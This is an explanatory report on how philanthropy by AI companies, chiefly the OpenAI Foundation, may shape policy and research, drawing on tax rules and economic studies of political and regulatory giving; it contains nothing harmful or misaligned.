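# How AI company philanthropy can shape policy and research agendas

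## What AI companies give and through which legal vehicles

AI company philanthropy is the donation of money, computing credits, model access or staff time by companies that develop and sell advanced AI models, and by charities tied to those companies. The best-known US donors are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta. They give to universities, community groups, newsrooms and AI safety researchers. Some recipients also study the companies, report on them or advise governments on how to regulate them, so the donations can affect policy even when nobody involved considers them political.

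Arguments about AI companies' giving usually concern political access, legitimacy or steering. Political access is the chance to be heard by legislators or regulators. Legitimacy is public and official acceptance of a company as a trustworthy participant in debates about its own conduct. Steering is a change that a donor's money causes in what grantees study, say or leave unsaid, whether or not the donor intended it. If a university lab shelves a project on chatbots and employment because a company has offered money for work on medical AI, that is steering, even if the company didn't know about the project.

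### The legal vehicles

US tax rules separate philanthropy from lobbying and from political spending. A charitable gift goes to an organisation exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which must use it for a public purpose. For such an organisation, lobbying means trying to influence legislation by approaching legislators or urging the public to do so. Political spending is money meant to sway elections. Charities may not support or oppose candidates, but their work on ballot measures counts as lobbying, which they may do within limits. Commenting to a government agency on a proposed regulation is not lobbying under these rules, so charities can file any number of comments.

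A company and its staff can give money through six main routes. The table summarizes the federal rules. Tax-exempt organizations file a yearly tax return called Form 990, and private foundations file a version called Form 990-PF.

| Vehicle | Who controls the money | Tax | Lobbying and campaigning | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct corporate gift | Company managers | The company deducts gifts to charities, but only the part between 1% and 10% of its taxable income | The company may lobby, without a deduction; it may not give to federal candidates | Lobbying reports, but no required list of gifts |
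| Corporate foundation | A board that the company usually appoints | The company deducts what it pays in; the foundation pays 1.39% on investment income and must pay out about 5% of its assets a year | Neither, though it may give general support to charities that lobby | Every grant, and large donors, on Form 990-PF |
| Public charity | Its own board | Donors deduct gifts; the charity has no payout duty | Limited lobbying, no campaigning for candidates | Grants above $5,000 on Form 990, but not donors' names |
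| Social welfare group | Its own board | No charitable deduction for donors | Unlimited lobbying; campaigning if that is not its main activity | Spending and grants on Form 990, but mostly not donors' names |
| Political action committee (PAC) | The committee's officers | No deduction for donors | Campaigning is its purpose | Donors and spending, in reports to election authorities |
| Employee's donor-advised fund | A sponsoring charity, which nearly always follows the employee's advice | The employee deducts the gift on paying in; no payout duty for the account | No campaigning; it may support charities that lobby | The sponsor's grants as a whole, but not whose advice lay behind each |

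Tax relief and political freedom trade off against each other here. Disclosure follows no such pattern. A PAC must name its donors, while a social welfare group can do much of the same work and keep most of its donors private. The group can also give to a "super PAC", a committee that may take unlimited corporate money as long as it does not coordinate with candidates, and the super PAC then reports the group's name instead of the original donor's. (A company's own PAC may give to federal candidates, but only from money that employees and shareholders contribute.)

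In-kind support is harder to trace than cash. Charities don't count donated services as contributions on Form 990, so free staff time, and possibly free computing, may never appear there as a gift.

A public charity that opts for the expenditure test may spend no more than $1 million a year on lobbying, however large it is. Below that ceiling, the limit is 20% of the first $500,000 of its charitable spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the $500,000 after that, and 5% of the rest. OpenAI's charity spent $7,775,308 in 2024, according to OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for that year. Its allowance was therefore $225,000 plus 5% of $6,275,308, or $538,765, and it listed no lobbying costs. A charity reaches the ceiling when it spends $17 million, so one that spends $1 billion a year may use only 0.1% of that for lobbying. If giving on that scale affects policy, it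 will mostly do so through the research it pays for, the groups it supports and the relationships it builds.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and later added for-profit subsidiaries. On 28 October 2025 it finished restructuring the business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose. The nonprofit kept control and took the name OpenAI Foundation. It received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, according to KPBS (2025).

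The New York Times, which had obtained the foundation's new tax filing, reported on 1 December 2026 that the foundation's assets had reached about $167 billion by the end of 2025, making it the largest US charity by estimated assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the report at length. The total consists of about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares. A year earlier, the foundation had about $14 million on hand.

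Almost none of the $167 billion is cash. Both parts are claims on OpenAI, which is privately held, so the foundation can turn them into grant money only by finding private buyers or waiting until the company goes public. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 without settling on a date, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026). Even after a listing, a very large sale would probably push the price down. A 10% fall in OpenAI's valuation would reduce the foundation's wealth by about $17 billion, roughly 400 times what it gave away in 2025. That gives the foundation's directors a financial reason to care about any regulation that might lower OpenAI's value, whether or not they think the regulation is good, though it doesn't show that they have acted on that reason.

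**Public charity status.** Most charities endowed by a single company or family are private foundations, but the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity. *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, by the tax scholar Ellen Aprill, explains why it still qualified after the restructuring. A charity passes the main test for this status if at least a third of its support over five years comes from the public. The OpenAI charity's 2024 return reports $7,693,730 in public gifts from 2020 to 2024 out of $8,868,826 in total support, or 86.75%. The test counts gifts and income, not the size of the endowment. It also excludes gains from selling capital assets, so the foundation could sell billions of dollars in shares without lowering its percentage, but large dividends would lower it.

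A private foundation with $167 billion would have to pay out about $8.4 billion a year. Together with its insiders, it also generally could not hold more than 20% of a business's voting stock, a limit that is hard to reconcile with controlling a company. The OpenAI Foundation is exempt from both rules because it is a public charity. There is a reasonable case for this, since a fixed payout could force it to quickly sell shares that have no ready market. But it also means that no rule requires the foundation to give at any particular pace.

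The foundation made $7,610,333 in grants in 2024, about 82% of it for AI safety research. In 2025 it awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, nearly all of it through a single round of community grants, the People-First AI Fund. *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that the round gave $40.5 million to 208 groups. The $41 million is about 0.02% of $167 billion, but the comparison is a little unfair because the foundation held its new stake for only the last two months of the year.

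The plans for 2026 are much larger. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, published in March, board chair Bret Taylor wrote that the foundation "expects to invest at least $1 billion" over the following year in life sciences, jobs and economic impact, AI resilience and community programmes. AI resilience is the foundation's name for work on the risks of more capable AI, including biosecurity, children's safety and model testing. News reports such as Beaty's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (2026) treated the statement as a firm promise of grants. Taylor's wording was looser, but the foundation does seem to be following through. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (凤凰网, 2026).

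The $1 billion includes the first instalments on an earlier $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience. Taylor set no deadline for the $25 billion, which would take 25 years to pay out at $1 billion a year.

**The attorneys general.** The restructuring could go ahead only if the attorneys general of California and Delaware did not object, since both supervise charitable assets. They attached conditions, which appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The main ones are these:

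- The foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. This power comes from a special class of stock, Class N, and does not depend on the size of the foundation's financial stake.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh shareholders' financial interests.
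- A Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation and can halt the release of a model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board.
- Within a year, at least one more foundation director must also serve only on the foundation's board.
- The company must supply the foundation with staff, models and other support that it reasonably needs, free of charge.
- The foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a move of either headquarters out of the state.

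These conditions protect the foundation's say over safety and the company's purpose but do little about its grants. Neither document sets a minimum payout, keeps company executives out of decisions on what to fund, or requires directors to step aside when a grant touches on a policy question in which OpenAI has a stake. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties, but the company's chief compliance officer helps provide it. Charity law does set an outer limit. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Example Is Lesson for Nonprofit Tandem Entity Formation* explains that public charities hold their assets in public trust and that the tax authority restricts spending that serves private interests. A real charitable grant would not normally breach that limit if goodwill for a related company were a side effect.

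The charity's 2024 return lists nine voting directors: Sam Altman, who is also the company's chief executive, and Taylor, Kolter, Lawrence Summers, Adam D'Angelo, Susan Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo and Paul Nakasone. OpenAI counted all but Altman as independent under the form's definition. The charity did not pay the other eight, but related organisations, meaning the for-profit side, paid them between $53,494 and $143,702 each.

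In September 2026 Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, found that every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had recently added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, and each runs a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer. Days after the group's finding, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined the foundation's board and its safety committee. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) refers only to the nonprofit board. If he stays off the company's board, his arrival meets Delaware's requirement of two foundation-only directors by late October 2026. California instead requires "at least one current" foundation director besides Kolter to serve only on the foundation's board. Read literally, that means someone who was already a director in October 2025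 has to give up a company seat.

How much the overlap matters depends on the decision. The safety committee has some record of acting independently. Kolter testified in court that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Grantmaking has no equivalent body. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that other nonprofits and foundations worry about its independence and accountability. Staffing gives them some grounds, because people from OpenAI lead the programmes closest to the company's regulatory interests. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the AI resilience programme, which plans to pay for independent testing of AI models and for new industry standards. Anna Makanju, formerly OpenAI's vice president of global impact, runs the programme for civil society. Jacob Trefethen, who came from an outside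 grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, heads life sciences, the programme furthest from those interests. Taylor said in March that the board was looking for an executive director, but by September, according to Not For Private Gain, the foundation still had no chief executive.

### Other companies and their founders

No charity of this kind controls any of the other large AI companies. Google gives cash, staff time and cloud credits through its philanthropic arm, Google.org. Microsoft runs much of its giving in-house, under the name Microsoft Elevate, and a large part of it is donated or discounted technology. Meta also gives directly. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which people often confuse with Meta's giving, belongs to Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan personally. The public can add up the OpenAI Foundation's grants from its tax return, but for direct corporate gifts it mostly has to rely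 on what the companies choose to announce.

At Anthropic, the largest sums may come from individuals. The founders of Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to give large portions of their shares to charity once the companies go public, Aprill writes in *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress' Ire*, and the tax treatment makes shares a much better gift than cash. If a founder holds stock worth $100 million that cost almost nothing, selling it first would trigger federal tax of up to 23.8% on the gain and leave about $76 million to donate and deduct. Donating the shares directly gives the charity the full $100 million and lets the founder deduct the same amount, subject to yearly limits. Several members of Congress object to the lost revenue.

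Founders' gifts of their own company stock are not legally company money, and founders may well fund causes that their companies would not. But the shares are worth more when the company does well, and recipients know where the wealth came from. If a founder puts the stock into a donor-advised fund, outsiders cannot tell which grants the stock funded.

### Intentions, conduct and results

If the OpenAI Foundation paid a university group to test AI models, evidence of its motives would come from strategy papers, emails, or a pattern in whom it funds and whom it turns down. A public statement like Taylor's is also some evidence, though the donor chose what to publish. The group's response to the grant is a separate question. It might run tests it would have run anyway, drop an awkward one, or write to a regulator in support of a rule that OpenAI also favours. Whether any law or body of research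 then turns out differently depends on many other people, including rival funders, other researchers and legislators with their own reasons.

Answering one of these questions settles little about the others. A donor hoping to buy goodwill may end up funding damaging findings about its own products, while one with no ulterior motive can shift a field's direction simply by being its largest source of money. A grantee may echo its donor's position in a regulatory filing because the two agreed long before the grant, though the money might still have made the grantee more vocal. Showing that a grant changed a policy or a line of research requires a reasonable estimate of what would have happened without it.

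## How corporate giving follows political access and builds goodwill

Economists can estimate how much of large US companies' charitable giving depends on politics by looking at what happens when members of Congress change committees or leave office. The reasons for these changes usually have little to do with any one company's charity budget, so if the company's gifts to a member's district rise and fall with them, politics probably explains some of the giving. The evidence for this is good, but there is less evidence on whether companies get anything in return, and almost none of it concerns AI companies.

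### Why a local charity matters to a legislator

When a company pays for a youth centre, the local member of Congress receives nothing from the company but can speak at the opening, appear in the local paper and mention the centre on a website. Voters who like the centre may then think better of both the member and the company. The political scientist David Mayhew called this credit claiming, and argued in 1974 that members of Congress spend much of their working time looking for chances to do it. They usually claim credit for federal spending, but they can also claim it for a well-known local charity.

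Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020), in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, give several examples of companies donating to charities linked to members of Congress. Senator Patty Murray told voters on her website that she was proud to have helped establish a housing trust for farmworkers in Washington State, and the trust's donors included the foundations of JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. Senator Orrin Hatch often attended golf tournaments for a Utah families' charity that received grants from large banks and drug companies. The tournaments made him visible in his home state and gave donors a chance to talk to him. In 2010 the Walmart Foundation gave $6,000 to a charity named after Joe Baca, a California congressman on the House Financial Services Committee, while Walmart was fighting the card networks over fees. These examples show why a company might expect a politician to notice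 its gift, though they don't show that any politician did anything in return.

Companies also seem to care about committee members' voters outside their charitable giving. Cuny and Kim found that firms advertise more to those voters around congressional hearings, especially when the member is senior or the voters are politically engaged.

### What happens when committee seats change

Bertrand and colleagues collected the tax returns of 324 foundations tied to companies that were in the Fortune 500 or S&P 500 in 2014. The returns cover 1998 to 2014 and list each grant above about $4,000, with the recipient's name and city. The average foundation gave nearly $6 million a year to about 125 recipients. The researchers matched each charity to its congressional district and added up what each foundation gave in each district during each two-year Congress. More than 90% of these totals were zero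 because most foundations give in only a few places.

They then needed a measure of how useful each member of the House of Representatives was to each company. Companies must report which issues they lobby on, so the researchers took the issue on which a company spent the most in a given Congress (or several, if they tied) and checked whether the district's member sat on a committee that handles it. In symbols, for company *f*, district *d* and Congress *t*:

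$$\text{IssuesCovered}_{fdt}=\sum_c\sum_i l_{fit}\,x_{ic}\,\text{Membership}_{cdt}$$

Here *l* is 1 if issue *i* is a top lobbying issue for the company, *x* is 1 if committee *c* oversees that issue, and Membership is 1 if the district's member sits on that committee. Each term is otherwise 0. A bank that lobbies mainly on banking would score 1 in a district whose member sits on the one committee that handles banking. If the member moved from that committee to one that doesn't handle banking, the score would fall to 0.

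The main regression relates this score to giving:

$$\ln(1+\text{Contributions}_{fdt})=\beta_0+\beta_1\ln(1+\text{IssuesCovered}_{fdt})+\delta_{fd}+\gamma_{dt}+\varepsilon_{fdt}$$

The regression tests whether a company gives more in a district when the district's member becomes more relevant to its lobbying, compared with what it usually gives there and what other companies are giving there at the time. The firm-district effect, δ, controls for everything constant about a company's relationship with a place. For example, Bank of America has many employees in New York and gives to charities there, and New York's members like to sit on the Financial Services Committee, so a simple comparison would show a link between giving and committee seats even if the bank ignored politics. The district-time effect, γ, controls for anything that makes a district more attractive to all companies at once,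 such as a local boom.

The researchers ran the same regression on contributions from the companies' PACs, which are a useful benchmark because they exist to influence politics. The table shows the main estimates, with standard errors in brackets. The top two rows give elasticities, which are roughly the percentage change in giving when the measure of issues covered rises by 1%. The bottom row gives the approximate proportional change in giving during a member's last term.

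| What changes | Foundation grants in the district | PAC contributions to the member |
|---|---|---|
| Issues covered, with firm-district and district-time effects | 0.089 (0.015) | 0.559 (0.015) |
| Issues covered, with firm-time effects added | 0.040 (0.015) | 0.637 (0.016) |
| The member's last term in office | −0.050 (0.021) | −0.316 (0.020) |

Corporate charitable giving responds to committee seats, but much more weakly than PAC giving does. The firm-time effects in the middle row control for changes in a company's overall generosity and cut the charity estimate by more than half. The remaining estimate is small but statistically significant.

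The companies' own lobbying choices could be driving the result, because more than half of the variation in the score comes from companies changing the issues they lobby on. For example, a food company that opens a plant in a farming district might start both lobbying on agriculture and giving to local charities because of the plant, and the district's member may well sit on the agriculture committee. To check, the researchers held each company's issues fixed for the whole period, so that only changes in committee assignments could affect the score. The estimates fell slightly but stayed significant. The estimates were also at least 30–40% larger for committee chairs and the senior members of the minority party, as expected if companies care about influence.

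In a harder test, which uses individual grants instead of district totals, the district effect was no longer statistically significant once all the controls were included. Bertrand and colleagues argue that this test understates the effect, because a company can please the same member of Congress by funding one local charity this year and another the next. Their simulations support this argument. For charities that changed districts only because the boundaries were redrawn, the effect was significant even with all the controls. I find this result fairly persuasive, because the charity and its work stay the same while its representative changes.

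The response was strongest for education and human services charities, and the researchers could not detect it for health, environment or the arts. Voters plausibly notice schools and social services most, but the differences between sectors are too imprecise to rely on.

The bottom row of the table comes from districts where a member left Congress once during the period, through retirement, death, scandal or a primary defeat. In the member's last term, foundation grants to the district fell by about 5% and PAC contributions by about 27%. Both then recovered as the successor gained seniority. The fall in grants is more telling than the fall in PAC money, because local charities need as much money as before, while a retiring member has no campaign to pay for. This test cannot include the district-time effects, so a local downturn that coincided with a member's departure could explain some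 of the fall in grants.

**Charities with a politician on the board.** Members of Congress must disclose the positions they hold at most kinds of nonprofit. The researchers used these disclosures to identify 1,087 nonprofits with ties to 451 members. A nonprofit with a politician on its board was more than four times as likely to receive a corporate foundation grant as unconnected nonprofits of similar size, sector and location. Before any adjustment, an average of 5.15 foundations gave to each connected nonprofit, compared with 0.08 for the rest.

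The fourfold gap in that comparison can't separate political motives from prestige, because a famous hospital attracts both senators and corporate donors, and the controls explain less than a tenth of the variation in who gets grants. A better test of what politics causes is to follow the same company and the same charity over time and see whether a grant becomes more likely when the politician on the board gains a relevant committee seat. Each additional relevant issue raises the chance of a grant only slightly, by about 3.5% of its usual level of about 0.4% a year. In the most demanding version of the test, the estimate is 0.237 with a standard error of 0.145 (in thousandths), which is too imprecise to rule out zero.

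### How much of the giving is political

Bertrand and colleagues used the two elasticities in the middle row to estimate the political share of corporate charity. They treat a company's giving as a mix of political charity, which responds to committee seats, and ordinary charity, which does not. They also assume that PAC money is entirely political, and that political charity responds to committee seats exactly as strongly as PAC money does. The response of total giving is then the political share multiplied by the PAC response, so

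$$\text{political share}=\frac{0.040}{0.637}\approx 0.063$$

or 6.3%. US companies gave about $18 billion to charity in 2014, and 6.3% of that is about $1.13 billion. This is roughly 2.5 times what PACs gave to candidates that year and 35% of what all groups spent on federal lobbying. Charity's response is only a sixteenth as strong as that of PAC money, but there is far more charity to respond. The average foundation gave $21,360 per district in each Congress, and the average company PAC gave $509.

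The assumption of equal responses comes from a simple model. Suppose a company's influence is

$$\tau = A\,C^{\alpha}P^{\beta},\qquad \alpha+\beta<1$$

where *A* is the value of the member's committee seat, *C* is political charity and *P* is PAC money. A company that weighs influence against cost will spend on each until another dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of influence. In this model, that makes both *C* and *P* fixed multiples of τ. If a better committee seat raises τ by 10%, the company raises both kinds of spending by 10%.

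A committee seat might not raise the value of PAC money and charity equally. If it raises the value of PAC money twice as much, political charity would respond only half as strongly as PAC money. The divisor then falls to about 0.32, and the political share doubles to 12.6%, or about $2.3 billion. If the seat instead raises the value of charity twice as much, the share falls to about 3%. The researchers had no independent evidence on which is closer to the truth. Legal limits on PAC contributions could also hold down the PAC response, which would make 6.3% too high. But Bombardini and Trebbi (2025), in *The Political Power of Firms*, note that these limits often don't constrain contributions.

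The published range for the share, 2.7% to 10.4%, accounts for statistical noise but not for doubts about the model. With the looser controls in the table's top row, the estimated share is 15.9%.

The $1.13 billion is also an extrapolation, because it applies the 6.3% to $18 billion that includes companies' direct gifts, while the data cover only foundations, which gave about $5.5 billion in 2014. If the 6.3% applied only to foundations, the total would be about $350 million, less than the $464 million that PACs gave. The researchers suspect that direct gifts are, if anything, more political, because companies don't have to disclose them, which is plausible but untested. The comparison with PACs is more reliable for the companies in the sample, where 6.3% of $21,360 is about $1,350 per district, well above the $509 from PACs.

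On the baseline estimate, about 94% of corporate giving does not follow committee seats. Some of that could still serve a political purpose. A company that funds the same museum every year to stay on good terms with a whole delegation would not change its giving when one member switches committees, so its gifts would count as ordinary charity under this method. Bombardini and Trebbi make the related point that, with political money generally, a threat can influence a politician even if the company never spends anything. A legislator who worries that a company might stop funding a local clinic may be careful around that company even if the grant never changes.

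Nor did Bertrand and colleagues measure what the companies received. They do not show that a member voted differently, took a meeting or even knew about a grant. Their results concern where companies send money, which is good evidence about what companies hope for and weak evidence about what they get. (The same researchers have also studied whether charities support their donors in comments on proposed regulations.)

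### Giving aimed at regulators

Companies might also want to please regulators. In *Targeted Corporate Philanthropy*, Vansteenkiste (2026) studied almost a million donations by US companies involved in 6,067 mergers and acquisitions, many of which needed official approval. State regulators have a say over deals between utilities. Before announcing such deals, the buyers increased their giving by 14% in parts of the target's home state where the target had no particular ties. The pattern did not appear in deals between companies in unregulated industries or in deals that crossed industries.

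Vansteenkiste found a cleaner test in federal antitrust enforcement. After announcing a deal to buy a rival, companies increased donations in counties with a Justice Department office. When the department closed regional offices in 2013, they withdrew those donations. Giving near the target company's operations did not change significantly, so a general decline in merger-related charity can't explain the withdrawal. The pattern suggests that companies donated to win favor with antitrust officials.

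Vansteenkiste also found that deals closed faster when the buyer had made donations of this kind. This comes closer to showing a benefit than anything in the congressional research, but it is a correlation. Buyers that plan their donations carefully probably also prepare their regulatory filings carefully, which could explain the faster closings.

Companies with a record of breaking the rules seem to use charity somewhat differently, giving more locally after they lose a political ally. *Buying Local Favor?* (Islam, Rahman and Vansteenkiste, 2023) followed more than 800,000 business sites from 2006 to 2021 and looked at close elections, where the winner is partly a matter of luck. In districts where a company had past violations, its sites were 3.1% more likely to give locally if its political connections stayed the same. After the company unexpectedly lost an ally in Congress, the figure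 rose to 9.4%.

Giving rose within 25 miles of the site and fell slightly elsewhere, whereas gifts meant to win over the new member should have risen across the district. Islam and colleagues conclude that the companies wanted the goodwill of workers and neighbours, who can report violations to inspectors. Among companies with little to fear from inspectors, they found the same positive link between political ties and charity that Bertrand and colleagues found. Among companies with more to fear, the link was negative, with charity substituting for a political ally. So a company may donate more because it has an ally in Congress or because it has just lost one.

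### What goodwill is worth

The studies so far concern where companies give. Others test whether officials or investors treat companies with better reputations more favourably. Most of these measure social responsibility in general, which includes labour relations and pollution as well as philanthropy, so they are only indirect evidence about donations.

*Gaining Access by Doing Good* (Werner, 2015) followed S&P 500 companies for 11 years and found that those with better reputations for social responsibility testified before Congress more often. The strength of the link varied with a company's existing political activity and the policymakers' party. Werner's explanation is that busy policymakers use reputation as a shortcut when deciding whom to hear, which would help a donor even if nobody involved had a particular gift in mind. Another possible explanation is that companies with good reputations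 tend to be the large, well-staffed businesses that committees like to hear from. An invitation to testify is hard to get and is a reasonable sign of influence, according to Walton College's *How Investors React to Congressional Testimony* (2019), although committees also call companies in to criticise them.

**Penalties.** *Crime, Punishment and the Value of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong, Kubik and colleagues, 2019) looks at 131 cases from 1989 to 2016 in which US companies faced penalties for bribing foreign officials. Companies nearly always settle these cases with prosecutors. Each side decides what to accept based on what it expects to happen if talks fail, so a company that a jury would like can hold out for a smaller penalty. Prosecutors might also give such a company the benefit of the doubt.

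The researchers compared each penalty with the revenue the company had gained from its bribes. They also scored each company against others in its industry on about 60 indicators of social responsibility. A score one point higher was associated with a penalty about 30% lower, or $6.6 million less on the average penalty of $22 million.

Responsible companies might get smaller penalties because they commit milder offences, in ways the revenue figures don't capture. To address this, Hong and colleagues used an instrument, a variable that should affect a company's penalty only by changing its responsibility score. They chose the length of the legal code in the company's home state, adjusted for population, on the theory that more state law pushes companies to behave better but has no bearing on bribes paid abroad. With this method, the estimated reduction in penalties grew to 65%, or $14.3 million.

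The 65% figure comes from reading a coefficient of −0.65 on a logarithmic scale as a percentage, but the exact conversion is about 48%. The researchers also had to estimate bribery revenue for 48 of the 131 cases. The instrument is open to question because states with longer legal codes have higher earnings and better-paid judges and are less often in the South. Companies based in those with longer codes may also have better lawyers. Controlling for earnings, judges' pay and region made the estimated effect larger but less precise, which is mildly reassuring. Because philanthropy is only a small part of the score, the study doesn't show how much leniency a donation would buy.

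Political connections are another possible explanation. Kaishu Wu and Wenjia Yan found that politically connected companies also pay meaningfully lower penalties under the same bribery law, according to the University of Waterloo's *Politically connected firms face softer penalties for bribery*. Bertrand and colleagues showed that companies that give to charity in a district also tend to give PAC money there, so a study of reputation could easily measure some of the effect of connections.

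Companies act as if a good reputation helps them. *Giving Beyond Borders*, a study of US multinationals, found that when prosecutors pursued one company for bribery, other US companies operating in the same foreign country increased their donations there, but the company being pursued did not. This fits better with companies giving as a precaution than as an apology.

**Protection after accidents.** *Winning us with trifles* (Luo, Kaul and Seo, 2018) tested whether philanthropy works like insurance in the US petroleum industry, where companies must report oil spills. The stock market reacted less harshly to a spill when the company had given more to charity, but companies that gave more also spilled more the following year. For every $100,000 donated, the next year's additional spills did between $160,000 and $1.9 million of damage, according to the Carlson School of Management's *Carlson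 Faculty Show The Dark Side of Corporate Philanthropy Reputation Insurance*. The link between giving and later spills was stronger in Republican-leaning states, where the researchers expected less public pressure on business.

Companies that know their pipelines are in poor shape may donate more because they have more reason to want protection. The paper's subtitle calls this adverse selection, the insurance term for riskier customers being more likely to buy cover. Donations could also lead to spills if managers who feel protected take less care. Either way, people who take generosity as a sign of safe operations will sometimes trust the wrong companies. But the protection measured here was a smaller fall in the share price, which reflects investors' reactions and doesn't show that any regulator was lenient.

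### AI companies and their data centers

Nobody appears to have published an equivalent test on AI companies. Some of these companies were already large and public by 2014, but Bertrand and colleagues report no separate results for them, and the study's data end a year before OpenAI was founded.

Researchers will be able to use the OpenAI Foundation's returns to map its grants by congressional district and compare them with members' committee seats, but for now this would reveal very little. The original study pooled more than 1,400 combinations of a foundation and a two-year Congress, and its estimate of the charity effect still had a standard error of 0.015. With one foundation and one Congress, the standard error would be very roughly 38 times as large, or 0.57, which is far too big to detect an effect of 0.040. There would also be no earlier giving to compare with. A map showing that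 many of the 208 groups in the foundation's 2025 community round were in important members' districts would prove nothing by itself.

AI companies need land, power and often tax relief from local and state officials to build data centers, and some already fund community projects near their sites. Meta, for example, has offered grants to schools and nonprofits in its data center communities. These gifts have an obvious charitable justification, since the neighbours put up with construction and heavy demand on the local grid. They could also make it awkward for a county board to turn down an expansion.

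Companies largely don't disclose their direct gifts, so there is no comprehensive public record for separating the two motives. A researcher would have to compile the gifts from announcements and local records, then match them to the dates of zoning votes, tax agreements and utility rulings. A design based on Vansteenkiste's merger study could compare giving in the chosen county with giving in similar counties that the company did not choose, starting well before the public announcement. The grants would look like compensation if they tracked the burden on residents, and more like the donations that followed the Justice Department's offices if they clustered before votes and faded once the permits were secure.

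## How grantees support their donors before regulators

When a company objects to a proposed regulation, officials can guess that it is worried about its profits. The same objection is harder to discount when it comes from a charity or a civil rights group. A company may therefore gain from its giving if the recipients tell regulators what it would like them to hear, even if no official notices the gifts. Grantees of large US companies tend to comment on the same rules as their donors, in somewhat similar words. It is less clear how often the money changes what they say.

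### How agencies make rules and weigh comments

Federal agencies write most of the detailed rules that US companies must follow. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out how they do it, in a process known as notice and comment:

1. The agency publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice explains the rule's purpose and how it would change existing regulations.
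2. Anyone may send written comments, usually for 30 to 60 days. Most agencies post them on a public website, regulations.gov.
3. Officials consider the comments. If they change the proposal substantially, they publish a supplemental notice and invite comments again.
4. The agency publishes the final rule, along with a discussion of its reasons and of how it dealt with the comments.
5. Opponents can challenge the rule in court, relying on objections that commenters raised.

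An agency doesn't have to do what commenters ask, but the threat of a lawsuit gives it a strong reason to consider serious objections.

Agencies need comments because companies usually know more than officials about what a rule would cost, though companies also have an interest in exaggerating. Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that a proposed rule would do more harm than good. A company that would object either way tells them nothing by objecting. A consumer group is more informative if it would object 80% of the time to a harmful rule and only 20% of the time to a sound one. If the group objects, the chance that the rule is harmful becomes

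$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2}=0.8$$

If the company has paid the group to object regardless of the rule's merits, the right figure is still 50%. Officials who don't know about the payment will think it is 80%.

Some evidence suggests that policymakers respond to support from a mix of interests. Chicago Booth's *Lobbying's Secret Frontier* describes research by the political scientist Geoffrey Lorenz, who examined the positions of 13,000 organisations on 4,700 bills in Congress. Committees were more likely to consider a bill when its supporters represented a wider range of interests than its opponents did. The number of supporters made no detectable difference.

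### Three patterns in the comments

The main evidence on grantees comes from *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021). The researchers started with 1,397 companies that had been in the Fortune 500 or S&P 500 and found charitable foundations for 532 of them. The foundations' tax returns list grants above $5,000 but not the recipients' tax numbers, so the researchers identified recipients by name, city and state.

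They then collected nearly a million documents that organisations had posted as comments on regulations.gov from 2003 to 2016, and used software to match the commenters to companies and grantees. The matched data include about 16,000 comments by companies and 52,000 by nonprofits that had received a grant from at least one of the foundations. If an organisation sent several documents about the same rule in one year, the researchers counted them as one comment.

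**Commenting on the same rules.** A co-comment is a comment by a grantee on a proposed regulation on which its donor has also commented. The main regression tests whether co-comments become more likely after a gift:

$$CC_{fgt}=\beta_0+\beta_1 D_{fg,t-1}+\delta_{fg}+\delta_t+\varepsilon_{fgt}$$

*CC* is 1 if company *f* and nonprofit *g* commented on the same rule in year *t*, and *D* is 1 if the company's foundation gave to the nonprofit in that year or the year before. The term δ_fg is a firm-grantee fixed effect. Like the firm-district effect in the committee-seat study, it makes the regression compare each pair with itself, here in years with and without a recent gift.

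In an average year, 0.175% of all possible pairs co-commented. The table shows how much a recent gift added to that chance under different controls.

| What the regression controls for | Added chance, in percentage points | Increase relative to 0.175% |
|---|---|---|
| Year only | 1.167 | 667% |
| Year, company and nonprofit | 0.727 | 415% |
| Year and each company-nonprofit pair | 0.133 | 76% |
| Each pair, plus each company's and each nonprofit's overall activity that year | 0.080 | 46% |

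The researchers prefer the third row, which gives the often-quoted figure of 76%. Controlling for pairs removes almost nine-tenths of the raw association in the first row, so most of the overlap between gifts and co-comments comes from lasting shared interests. For example, a drug company gives to health charities, and both comment on health rules. But shared interests that never change can't explain the 76% association that remains after this control.

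A company's gifts to a nonprofit strongly predicted that both would comment on the same rule the following year, but only weakly predicted that they would do so in the year of the gift. With the strictest controls, gifts made the year after a comment did not predict co-commenting, which suggests that companies were not mainly rewarding nonprofits for comments they had already made.

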